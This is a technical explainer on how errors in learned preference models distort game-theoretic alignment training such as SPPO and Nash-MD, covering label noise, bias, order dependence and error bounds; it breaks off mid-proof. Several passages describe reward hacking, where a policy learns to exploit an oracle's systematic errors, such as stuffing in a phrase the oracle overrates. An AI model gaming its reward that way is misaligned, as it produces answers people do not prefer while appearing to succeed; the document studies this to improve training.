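# Errors in learned preference models and what they do to game-theoretic alignment training

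## How a learned preference model becomes the referee of a game

Game-theoretic alignment training uses contests to adjust a language model to what people like. Two models answer the same prompt, a referee judges which answer a person would prefer, and training makes winning answers more likely. This takes hundreds of thousands of contests, too many for people to referee, so developers train another neural network, the preference model, on a limited set of human comparisons and use it as the referee. Where the preference model is wrong, training favours answers that people don't prefer. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error and on the training algorithm.

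A *response* is the text a language model gives to a prompt, and each response is a move in the game. A *policy* is a language model treated as a probability distribution over responses, so π(y) is the probability that policy π gives response y. The notation omits the prompt because it stays fixed throughout. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the starting model, usually one that already follows instructions.

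### From votes to scores

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from human comparisons to two groups who independently proposed preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour. Designers often get this formula wrong, and the learner then collects reward without doing the task. The 2011 proposals instead inferred the goal from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better.

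The *true preference*, P*(y ≻ y′), is the probability that a person drawn from the target population prefers response y to response y′. It satisfies *antisymmetry*, meaning that P*(y ≻ y′) and P*(y′ ≻ y) sum to one. The *margin* is the distance between P*(y ≻ y′) and one half, so a pair on which people split 70 to 30 has a margin of 0.2.

The usual way to model these probabilities goes back to Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. Each response gets a single score r(y), and

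P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and a lead of log 2, about 0.69, gives 2/3. Elo ratings in chess work the same way. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer picks the scores that make the recorded human choices most probable, then trains the policy to earn a high average score without moving too far from the reference policy.

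### Cycles, and models that read two responses

A single score forces preferences to be transitive: if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. A group of people can break this rule even when each member obeys it. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three raters. The first ranks C above A above B, the second ranks B above C above A, and the third ranks A above B above C. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each preference has probability 2/3. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle.

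The scores a Bradley–Terry model gives the responses in the loop depend on how the developer sampled the data. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the distribution that generated the comparisons. If A, B and C appear equally often, each wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score and the model predicts 1/2 for every pair, which is off by 1/6 each time. If nearly all the sampled responses are B, the fit puts A about log 2 above B and C about log 2 below it. The model then gives A a probability of about 4/5 of beating C, while the raters prefer A to C only 1/3 of the time.

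It is less clear how often real preference data contain such loops. Munos and colleagues treat intransitivity in individuals as a long-standing research question and rely more on the intransitivity that can arise from aggregating preferences across people. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite the roughly 70% accuracy of Bradley–Terry models in practice as a sign that the form is too simple. This is weak evidence, because disagreement among raters limits the accuracy of any model.

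Even when preferences contain no cycles, the policy with the highest average score may not be the one most often preferred once a constraint binds. Munos and colleagues construct three responses whose preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly, with scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and then restrict the policy to give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second. Under that restriction, a mixture of the first two responses has the highest average score, but the third response alone is preferred to this mixture with probability 50/99, slightly more than half. A penalty for leaving the reference policy is a soft constraint of this sort.

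The alternative is a model with two inputs. It reads the prompt and both responses together and returns a number between 0 and 1. Munos and colleagues built theirs by prompting a language model to act as an expert rater of summaries, passing one of its output values through σ, and then training it on 92,820 human comparisons. The criterion is maximum likelihood, as before. With z = 1 when the person chose y and z = 0 when the person chose y′, the developer looks for the function P that maximises

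ℓ(P) = Σ [ z · log P(y ≻ y′) + (1 − z) · log P(y′ ≻ y) ],

summed over all comparisons in the data. To see why this is sensible, take one pair on which n people voted and k chose y. The sum for that pair is k·log p + (n − k)·log(1 − p), and its maximum lies at p = k/n, the observed share of votes. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the fitted function therefore equals P* on every pair that the data cover, whatever policy produced the responses. With finite data, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, its quality still depends on how many comparisons lie nearby. A single vote on a pair pulls the estimate all the way towards 0 or 1, and only what the network has learned from similar pairs pulls it back.

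The fitted function P̂ is called the *oracle*. It is the learned preference model that the training algorithm queries to find out which of two responses is better. It tends to be somewhat more accurate than a scoring model of the same size. In the summarisation work, peak test accuracy was about 0.78 for the pairwise model and 0.76 for the Bradley–Terry one. Ye and colleagues trained both kinds from the same starting models and found their accuracy within two percentage points on chat and safety comparisons. On reasoning tasks the pairwise model was clearly more accurate, with 80.7% against 74.2% for Gemma-2B and 94.8% against 87.8% for the larger Llama 3 8B. Preferences about mathematics and code are unlikely to be cyclic, so the gain there probably comes from taking both answers as input together. Accuracy measures only whether P̂ falls on the right side of one half, but the game uses its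 exact value.

### The preference game

A function P that assigns a probability to every pair of responses defines a two-player game, called the *preference game*, in which each player picks a policy. The payoff to π against π′ is its win rate P(π ≻ π′), the average of P(y ≻ y′) when y comes from π and y′ from π′. The two payoffs sum to one by antisymmetry, so what one player gains the other loses.

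A *Nash policy* is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the three-rater loop, a policy that always answers A is not one, because C beats it with probability 2/3. A policy that answers A, B and C with probability one third each ties with every opponent, so it is the Nash policy. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) describe this with terms from voting theory. A Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other, may not exist when preferences form a cycle, but the mixed solution, called a von Neumann winner, always does. They credit its use for learning from comparisons to Dudík and colleagues' 2015 work on dueling bandits, a simpler problem in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees which one wins.

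The mixed solution can also be less sensitive to small changes in the population. Munos and colleagues consider three types of people whose combined preferences form a loop, and make one type rarer by a small amount ε. In the Nash policy, the probability of one response falls by ε and the probability of each of the other two rises by ε/2. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry score puts all its probability on one response, and jumps to a different one when ε changes sign.

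To measure how far a policy is from this solution, researchers use the *duality gap*. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, define it as the best payoff any opponent can get against π, minus the worst payoff π can get against any opponent. In the preference game without penalties these are two sides of the same contest, so the definition reduces to

gap(π) = 2 · max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − 1.

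A policy that always answers A loses to its best opponent 2/3 of the time, so its gap is 1/3. The even mixture has a gap of zero. The gap cannot be negative, because every policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself.

Most versions of the game add a cost for moving away from the reference policy. The cost uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π shifts weight to responses that π_ref rarely gives. With a penalty of strength τ on both players, the payoff becomes

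P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π‖π_ref) + τ · KL(π′‖π_ref).

One main reason Ye and colleagues give for the penalty is that a preference model is accurate only near the responses it was trained on. Munos and colleagues give a similar reason and prove that the penalised game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

That equilibrium satisfies a short equation. Suppose the opponent plays the equilibrium policy π*. Each response y then has a definite win rate P(y ≻ π*), and the player faces an ordinary optimisation problem: get a high average win rate, less τ times the divergence from π_ref. The solution to any problem of that form multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the payoff divided by τ. At equilibrium this best reply must be π* itself, so

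π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π*) / τ ),

where ∝ means "equal up to the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one". The unknown policy appears on both sides, which is why the equation needs an iterative algorithm. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, write the same condition in terms of a network's logits, its raw outputs before they become probabilities, and describe it as the common target of the algorithms for this penalised game.

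The equation also follows from a single step of training. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the exact update, with step size η, as

π_next(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ητ) · π(y)^(1−ητ) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π) ).

Training has converged when π_next equals π. Cancelling the common power of π and taking the ητ-th root then gives the fixed-point equation above.

An example with two responses shows how τ affects the equilibrium policy. Suppose people prefer a to b with probability 0.7 and the reference policy gives each response half the time. Whatever the opponent does, a's win rate exceeds b's by 0.2, so the equilibrium odds of a against b are e^(0.2/τ). At τ = 0.1, the policy gives a about 88% of the time. At τ = 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues chose for their experiments, the odds are e^25 to one, so the policy almost never gives b.

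### One round of training

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, turned the game into a simple recipe, SPPO for short. It is a form of *self-play*, training a policy against itself or its own earlier versions. SPPO works on the game without the penalty towards π_ref and starts from an old rule for solving two-player games, the multiplicative weights update:

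π_next(y) ∝ π(y) · exp( η · P(y ≻ π) ).

The rule raises the probability of responses that beat the current policy more often than average and lowers the probability of the others. There are far too many possible responses to list, so SPPO approximates the rule from samples. One round goes as follows.

1. For each prompt, draw K responses from the current policy. Wu and colleagues used K = 5, with about 20,000 prompts in a round.
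2. Query the oracle on the pairs among these responses. Their oracle was PairRM, a pairwise model with 0.4 billion parameters, very small beside the policies of 7 and 8 billion that it judged.
3. Estimate each response's win rate against the current policy by averaging its oracle probabilities over all K samples, itself included. A response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 against the other four, and 0.5 against itself, gets 0.7.
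4. Choose which responses to train on. The experiments kept two for each prompt, the ones with the highest and lowest average PairRM score.
5. Adjust the network so that, for each response kept, log(π_next(y)/π(y)) comes as close as possible to η · (estimated win rate − 1/2), measured by squared error.

The new policy then becomes the current one, and the next round begins with fresh samples from it. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds.

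The last step is an ordinary regression. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative weights rule gives log(π_next(y)/π(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π) − log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Estimating Z requires extra oracle queries, so SPPO replaces log Z with η/2, which means that a response that wins half its contests keeps its probability. SPPO sets a separate target for each response, whereas older pairwise losses, such as the one in DPO (direct preference optimisation), fit only the difference between a winner and a loser. Wu and colleagues point out that such a loss can fall even if the winner's own probability doesn't rise, as long as the loser's falls faster.

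The scale of the targets determines how much a small error by the oracle matters. Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000, so the response with a win rate of 0.7 has a target log-ratio of 200. Over an answer of 400 tokens (the word fragments a language model produces one at a time), that averages half a unit per token. An error of 0.01 in the estimated win rate moves the target by 10.

Nash-MD and Nash-EMA, the two algorithms of Munos and colleagues, differ from SPPO mainly in the opponent. In Nash-MD (for mirror descent), the policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and π_ref, formed by raising their probabilities to powers, multiplying them and renormalising. In Nash-EMA, the opponent is a network whose parameters are an exponential moving average of the policy's past parameters, which is an easily computed approximation to a mixture of all its earlier versions. Both keep the penalty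 for moving away from π_ref, and for language models both use a policy gradient, whereas SPPO uses regression. They draw y from the policy and y′ from the opponent, then raise or lower the probability of y according to P̂(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The choice of opponent matters because plain self-play can circle around the equilibrium, as a rock-paper-scissors player may keep switching to whatever beat the last move. So SPPO's guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds, while the theory behind Nash-MD covers the last policy, which is the one a developer would deploy.

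The work of Munos and colleagues, first circulated in 2023, set the pattern for later research together with the papers of 2024. According to a 2026 survey by Cai and colleagues, early methods such as IPO (identity preference optimisation) trained a policy against a fixed opponent, which gives no protection against stronger ones. Self-play methods came next, and many of them, including SPPO, have guarantees for the average policy. Other methods aim for guarantees on the last policy. Cai and colleagues interpret the Nash policy as the aligned policy because no competitor can dominate it "under the induced preference relation", which in training comes from the learned preference function.

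### What the algorithm sees

Munos and colleagues describe replacing the learned referee with people who judge each pair of responses as the policy generates it. This removes the bias of an approximate model but requires people to be available at every step. Five responses per prompt make ten pairs, so one SPPO round of 20,000 prompts involves about 200,000 comparisons, more than twice the number of human judgements used to train the summarisation oracle.

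The oracle influences every step of training. In SPPO, it supplies the win rates used to compute the regression targets and selects the two responses that enter the training set. Wu and colleagues also chose their hyperparameters by the policy's average win rate on held-out prompts, with PairRM as the judge, so their check on training relied on the same oracle. The duality gap, which should shrink in theory, is also defined by the oracle's game. Ye and colleagues warn that when developers simply plug a learned preference model into a solver, optimisation can drive the policy towards pairs on which the estimate is unreliable, and a policy that rates highly under P̂ may do badly under P*. The training loop would not reveal this, because P* enters only through the human votes used to fit the oracle, and the algorithm computes everything after that from P̂.

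## The kinds of error a preference model makes

A preference model's error on a pair of responses is P̂(y ≻ y′) − P*(y ≻ y′), its predicted probability that y is preferred minus the share of people who really prefer y. An error of 0.1 can come from careless labelling, too few labels or a consistent bias towards long answers. More labels reduce some of these errors but not others, and only some follow a pattern that a policy can learn to exploit.

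### Errors that start with the votes

*Random label noise* means that a recorded label differs from what the annotator really preferred. For example, an annotator who prefers answer A might click on B by mistake, so B is recorded as the winner. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines two models of noisy data. In one, every label flips with the same probability ε, and in the other, flips are more likely when the two responses are close in quality. The paper cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a popular set of human comparisons, are noise.

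Uniform flips have a simple effect on what the oracle learns. If people prefer y with probability p, a noisy label favours y with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), which equals

1/2 + (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

The noise multiplies every margin by 1 − 2ε. At ε = 0.25, a pair on which people split 90 to 10 appears to split 70 to 30. The better response still comes out ahead as long as ε is below one half, but the probability is wrong, and more labels of the same quality won't correct it.

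*Finite-sample error* arises even when every vote is sincere. Suppose 60% of people prefer response y to an alternative, and ten people chosen at random vote. About one time in six, y gets four votes or fewer, so the majority favors the wrong response. With n votes, the typical error of a vote share is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true share, so halving the error takes four times as many votes. The error in Bradley–Terry scores also shrinks as 1/√n, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that the accuracy of these scores also depends on how well the comparisons connect the responses to one another.

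P* is a share of the population, so when annotators split 60–40, a good oracle should reproduce that split rather than treat it as an error. Such disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators disagreed on about 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences. Most of the disagreement came from taste or vague prompts. For example, annotators split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to a prompt asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift.

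When annotators disagree, the oracle makes an error if it gets the proportions wrong. A common cause is keeping only the majority label. With three annotators per pair, a response that 70% of people prefer wins the majority vote about 78% of the time, so the oracle would learn 0.78 instead of 0.70 even with unlimited data. Zhang and colleagues trained a scoring model on aggregated labels and found that the average score gap was 1.57 on pairs where annotators agreed and still 1.34 on pairs where they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every individual label didn't solve the problem.

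The annotators may also differ from the people the system is meant for. If 70% of annotators like technical answers but only 40% of users do, the oracle learns 0.7, and hiring more annotators of the same kind does not reduce the error of 0.3. Liu and colleagues treat the choice of target, such as average, subgroup or more personalized preferences, as an open statistical question.

### Bias, false confidence and unfamiliar responses

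*Systematic bias* is error tied to a feature of the response. If an oracle adds 0.1 to the win probability of any answer with bullet points, the same error occurs on every prompt where a list is possible. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this bias for length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger, then to undo the change in a second rewrite, which gave a comparable baseline. Three people judged each of 100 such pairs per feature. Across the five features, the preference models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

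A model can strongly favour a feature without being biased, because people may favour it too. The models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people also liked lists, and the scoring models conflicted with them on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the conflict rate was above 50%. The likely source is a mild imbalance in the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. A network can turn such a tendency into a general rule, and it can do so while fitting the data well. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a consistent preference for familiar formats, even when that preference has nothing to do with considered judgement.

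*Miscalibrated confidence* means that the oracle correctly predicts which response most people prefer but gives the wrong probability, for example 0.99 where people split 70 to 30. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) applied temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant before turning them into probabilities and so cannot change which response comes out ahead. For Gemma-2-9B, agreement with the majority stayed at 80.7%, while the mean squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.116 to 0.084. The population was simulated by another language model, which voted ten times per pair under randomly chosen personas.

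*Extrapolation error* occurs on responses unlike any in the training comparisons. Suppose all the answers in the data are 50 to 200 words long and longer ones tend to win. Two networks can fit these data equally well but disagree about a 1,000-word answer, because one has learned that longer is always better and the other that the benefit stops at 200 words. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) explains that the data don't directly constrain the fitted function outside the region they cover.

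*Order dependence* occurs only in models that read two responses together. Suppose the oracle gives y a win probability of 0.7 when y comes first, and gives y′ a win probability of 0.6 when y′ comes first. These sum to 1.3 instead of 1, which breaks antisymmetry, so one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. The theory of Munos and colleagues assumes antisymmetry, but prompted language models often violate it badly. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen-2.5-7B to state its confidence, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by 0.35 on average, and the verdict stayed the same after the responses were swapped in just under half of cases. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) estimates that when one Gemma judge saw each pair in a single order, about 88% of its choices simply followed the first position.

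The usual fix, which *SCOPE* (2026) adopts, is to query the model with the responses in both orders and average the results. In the example above, y gets (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55 and y′ gets 0.45. Averaging restores antisymmetry but can't add information, so a model that always picks the first response ends up with 0.5 on every pair. An antisymmetric model can also be inaccurate. The preference models of Formenti and colleagues are antisymmetric, but their combined prediction was wrong on 24.3% of 37,614 held-out comparisons, according to a synthetic judge that stood in for people.

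### What test accuracy leaves out

Developers usually summarise a preference model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which measures how often the model reverses the majority preference but ignores the size of its errors. If people prefer a response 51 to 49 and the model predicts 0.49, the prediction counts as wrong even though it is off by only 0.02. If they prefer it 95 to 5 and the model predicts 0.51, the prediction counts as correct, but the error is 0.44 and distorts win rates far more.

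Accuracy is also an average over the pairs in the test set, while training moves the policy towards other pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several experiments in which more accurate reward models did not produce better language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on it gave about equally good policies under a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy or had learned from different prompts, and a high benchmark score often didn't help.

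Two other measures keep the size of the error. The *worst-case error* is the largest gap over all pairs of responses:

ε_max = max over y, y′ of | P̂(y ≻ y′) − P*(y ≻ y′) |.

The *average error* is the root-mean-square gap over pairs drawn from a distribution μ, such as the one that produced the training data:

ε_avg(μ) = √( E over (y, y′) ∼ μ of [ ( P̂(y ≻ y′) − P*(y ≻ y′) )² ] ).

The average (root-mean-square) error cannot exceed the worst-case error, but it can be far smaller. For example, an oracle might be exact except that it overrates any response containing a certain phrase by 0.5. If this affects one pair in 10,000, the average error is 0.005 and the worst-case error is 0.5. Once a policy has learned to put the phrase into every answer, the average error on its contests with the reference policy is also 0.5, because μ has changed even though the oracle has not.

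The two measures also differ in how much a developer can find out about them. With one vote z per pair, equal to 1 if the person chose y and 0 otherwise, the expected squared difference between P̂ and z is

(P̂ − P*)² + P*(1 − P*).

The second term is the same for every oracle, so one vote per pair is enough to tell which of two oracles has the lower average error. Measuring how large that error is takes several votes per pair. The worst-case error covers every text a model could write, so a test set can only give a lower bound on it.

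### Noise in the labels and noise in a frozen oracle

While the oracle is learning, independent mistakes in the labels partly cancel. Im and Li analyzed this effect for DPO and related losses, in which the policy also serves as the preference model. They assume that the network's internal representations form two clusters, one for each kind of preference. If the clusters are tight and well separated, the risk of ranking a new pair wrongly stays close to zero for noise rates ε almost up to one half, given enough data. With poorer separation, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The factor is squared because flipped labels shrink the margin by a factor of 1 − 2ε, while sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels. The factor is 4 at a noise rate of 25% and 25 at a noise rate of 40%.

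Im and Li's experiments are consistent with this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of statements about a model's behaviour and flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels. As more labels were flipped, accuracy held up longer for the behaviour whose two classes were further apart in the network. But Im and Li define risk only by reversals, so their guarantee can hold even for an oracle whose every margin is too small.

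Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested noise on a larger scale in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people to label up to 300,000 pairs. They then trained much smaller scoring models on these labels and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. With clean labels, the best achievable improvement, as scored by the large model, grew in line with √(log M), where M is the number of labels. This growth is slow, since going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

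In the noisy runs, each label was drawn once at random from the Bradley–Terry probability and then kept fixed, whereas the clean labels always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred. The noisy labels differed from the clean ones in 33.6% of cases. The trend persisted, though the formula fit slightly less well. For the smallest model, the share of variance it explains fell from 99% to 95%.

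The 33.6% supports only limited conclusions. Labels drawn this way flip mostly where the two scores are close, so picking the worse response makes little difference. Relative to P*, these labels contain no mistakes and reflect real disagreement within the population. A curve can also keep its shape while being lower at every point. The experiment used scalar scores and one round of selection, so it leaves open what happens when a policy trains against the oracle for many rounds.

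Once training has fixed the oracle's parameters, its error on a given pair is constant, so averaging repeated queries doesn't reduce it. If P* is 0.50 and the oracle gives 0.53, it gives 0.53 every time. Fresh groups of voters would err in different directions, and their average would approach 0.50. SPPO averages over five sampled opponents, which reduces the variation due to which opponents are drawn and dampens errors that are unrelated from one opponent to the next. This averaging doesn't reduce an error shared by all of y's comparisons.

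Training also favours responses that the preference model overrates. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good, but the model's estimate of each one's win rate has a fixed random error with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. The errors cancel across all the responses, but the response with the highest estimate is overrated by about 0.1, and the updates shift probability towards it. A policy can learn these errors because the preference model has turned random noise in the labels into fixed errors on particular responses.

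*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared random and systematic errors on tasks where an automatic checker, or verifier, marks answers right or wrong. It reports that flipping rewards at random slowed training but led to similar final performance. Rewarding every answer that contained a chosen keyword made performance level off or collapse, depending on the keyword. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format only delayed training. This last finding may not carry over to preference games, because an antisymmetric oracle that underrates one response in a pair necessarily overrates the other. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes the same distinction. It calls an error random if, given the correct reward, the error is independent of the question and the response. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

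A prompted language model that samples its verdicts makes both random and systematic errors. The variation between repeated answers to the same question averages out over many queries, but the model's biases toward jargon and toward answers in a particular position remain.

### Does a pairwise model err more than a scalar one?

Munos and colleagues suggest that optimising preferences directly, without a scalar reward, might avoid reward hacking, where a policy earns reward without doing what its designers intended. Formenti and colleagues argue that pairwise models can be more prone to reward hacking because they have more to learn from the same labels.

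Their toy calculation starts with K responses and n votes on each of the M = K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The truth is scalar: each response has a reward r_i, and P*(y_i ≻ y_j) = 1/2 + r_i − r_j. The pairwise estimator uses the observed vote share for each pair and nothing else. With probability at least 1 − δ, its worst-case error is at most

√( log(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

The scalar estimator scores each response by adding up how far its vote share exceeds one half against every other response and dividing by K. It then predicts each pair from the difference in scores, and its worst-case error is at most

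√( 2(K − 1) · log(2K/δ) / (nK²) ).

For fixed δ, the pairwise bound is larger than the scalar bound by a factor of order √K. With 100 responses, 100 votes per pair and 95% confidence, the pairwise bound is about 0.25 and the scalar bound about 0.04. The scalar bound is smaller because all 9,900 votes on a response help to estimate its score, whereas the pairwise estimator has only 100 votes for each probability.

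Upper bounds can be loose, so comparing them doesn't show which estimator has the larger error. In this example, comparing the variances does. If votes are about equally noisy on all pairs, the standard error of the pairwise estimate is √(K/2) times that of the scalar estimate, so the errors themselves, and not just the bounds, differ by a factor of order √K.

These assumptions favour the scalar model, though, because its form is exactly right and the pairwise estimator treats every pair as unrelated to the rest. A neural pairwise model takes the text as input and shares its parameters across all pairs, so it pools information. Ye and colleagues measured similar accuracies for the two kinds of model on chat and safety comparisons, which gives no sign that the pairwise model has a large disadvantage, although accuracy may not capture all of it.

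When preferences form a cycle, more data reduces but doesn't eliminate the scalar model's error. In the three-rater loop, with n votes per pair, the expected squared error is (2/9)/n for the pairwise toy estimator and 1/36 + (4/27)/n for the scalar one. The pairwise estimator has the lower error from three votes per pair onward.

A Bradley–Terry model can fail to fit preferences even when they contain no cycles. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* states that the model fits exactly if and only if the log-odds of preferring each response to the next, log(p/(1 − p)), sum to zero around every loop of responses. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. These preferences are transitive, but Bradley–Terry scores that match the first two numbers imply that 69% prefer A to C.

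Self-play changes the distribution of responses from round to round. Munos and colleagues expect that a reward model must then be relearned, while a developer can keep a pairwise model and extend it with new comparisons. This argument is strongest when the pairwise model is flexible and has plenty of data. With few labels near the new responses, the pairwise model also has to extrapolate.

Studies give mixed evidence on whether prompted judges are more reliable when they compare two answers directly or score each separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that direct comparison makes a judge more susceptible to distractions such as an assertive tone, especially when the real difference between the answers is small. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges gave competing answers nearly the same scores, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten, yet still named winners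 when forced to choose, and often changed their choices when asked again. But *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) examined 3,662 pairs that had tied on separate scores although a reference judgement favoured one answer, and found that direct comparison picked the favoured answer 78.5% of the time.

These results are compatible. A direct comparison can recover small differences that are lost when scores are rounded, but a forced choice produces a winner even when there is no difference. An oracle that returns a probability can give 0.5 for such a pair if it has learned to recognise ties.

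## Converging to the equilibrium of the wrong game

Even a perfect solver finds an exact Nash policy only for the game that the oracle defines. Developers care about a different game, in which people's votes follow P*. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues point out in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) that most methods treat the learned preference function as if it were the truth. If the oracle's errors are small on every pair, no other policy can beat the solver's policy by much when real people judge. But even a tiny error can completely change which responses the policy gives.

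### How much the policy can lose

Let ε be the worst-case error, so P̂ and P* differ by at most ε on every pair of responses, and assume that both are antisymmetric. A win rate is an average over pairs, so for any policy π and any opponent π′,

P*(π′ ≻ π) ≤ P̂(π′ ≻ π) + ε.

Now suppose π has a duality gap of δ under the oracle. By the definition of the gap, no opponent beats π more than (1 + δ)/2 of the time under P̂, so none beats it more than (1 + δ)/2 + ε of the time under P*. Doubling this and subtracting one gives a bound on the *true gap*, the duality gap under P*:

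true gap of π ≤ δ + 2ε.

A Nash policy of the oracle's game has δ = 0, so its true gap is at most 2ε. With ε = 0.03, for example, no rival policy would win more than 53% of the time when real people judge. Further training can reduce δ to zero, but the 2ε term remains until someone improves the oracle.

The constant 2 can't be lowered. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.5 + ε, and the oracle gives 0.5. Always answering B is then a Nash policy of the oracle's game, and its true gap is 2ε.

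The bound goes back to *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015), which used it to learn a good mixed policy from noisy comparisons. The paper allows the estimated game to break antisymmetry, so the game's solution may win or lose on average instead of tying. The proof then has to use the error bound a second time to compare the solution with the true game, which gives a weaker guarantee of δ + 4ε in the units used here. If an oracle's verdicts depend on the order of the responses, only this weaker guarantee holds, unless the developer first averages over both orders.

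A worst-case error close to one half makes the bound useless. The oracle that overrates any response containing a certain phrase by 0.5 has 2ε = 1, and no duality gap can exceed 1 anyway. A sharper version of the bound uses only the errors that matter for the policy at hand:

true gap of π ≤ δ + 2 · max over y of [ P*(y ≻ π) − P̂(y ≻ π) ].

The bracket measures how much the oracle underrates a challenger y against the responses π gives. An error on a pair that includes none of those responses doesn't affect the bracket, although it may have influenced which policy the solver found. Errors of opposite sign also cancel when π mixes several responses.

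*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) extends the bound to people who judge several qualities separately. It also shows that if a developer estimates each pair from its own votes, using n randomly chosen comparisons among d responses, the loss shrinks roughly as d/√n. Ten times as many responses therefore require a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the loss the same. Language models have far too many possible responses to make ε small on every pair this way, so developers have to rely on the average error. Bounds that start from the average error also need a measure of coverage, like the one in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026).

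### A small error can replace the whole policy

Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 0.51, but the oracle gives 0.49. The Nash policy always answers A under P* but always answers B under P̂, so an error of only 0.02 moves all the probability from A to B. The true gap of the wrong policy is just 0.02, half of what the bound allows, because people prefer A by so little.

In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) let both margins shrink towards zero in a game with two options. The two payoff tables become almost identical, but their equilibria stay as far apart as two policies can be. The equilibrium jumps at the exact tie, where every policy is a Nash policy and any margin, however small, selects one of the extremes. Bhatia and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a small change in the payoffs can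 change the equilibrium substantially, while the payoff it achieves stays close to what it was.

A policy can concentrate on responses whose lead is too small to distinguish from noise, a problem Ahmed and colleagues call "fragile consensus". Separating a 51% preference from an even split by two standard errors takes about 10,000 votes on that pair, while preference datasets often contain a single vote per pair.

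Whether this matters depends on what A and B are. A developer can ignore the swap if they are two phrasings of the same recipe. But if they take opposite sides on a question that divides the public 51 to 49, two developers who hire different annotators may release models that always give opposite answers. Both models would have a true gap near zero, so measuring the gap wouldn't distinguish them.

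### What the KL penalty restores

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy removes the jump. Let π* be the equilibrium of the penalised game under P*, and π̂ the equilibrium under P̂, with the same τ and reference policy. Let d(y) = π̂(y) − π*(y) be the change in the probability of response y. The L1 distance between the policies is the sum of |d(y)| over all responses, which ranges from 0 for identical policies to 2 for policies that share no responses. The proof uses the fixed-point equation π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ), which each equilibrium satisfies under its own preference function.

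1. Take logarithms of both equations and subtract. The reference policy cancels, which leaves log(π̂(y)/π*(y)) = [ P̂(y ≻ π̂) − P*(y ≻ π*) ] / τ + a constant.
2. Multiply by d(y) and sum over all responses. The constant disappears because the changes d(y) sum to zero. The left side becomes KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂).
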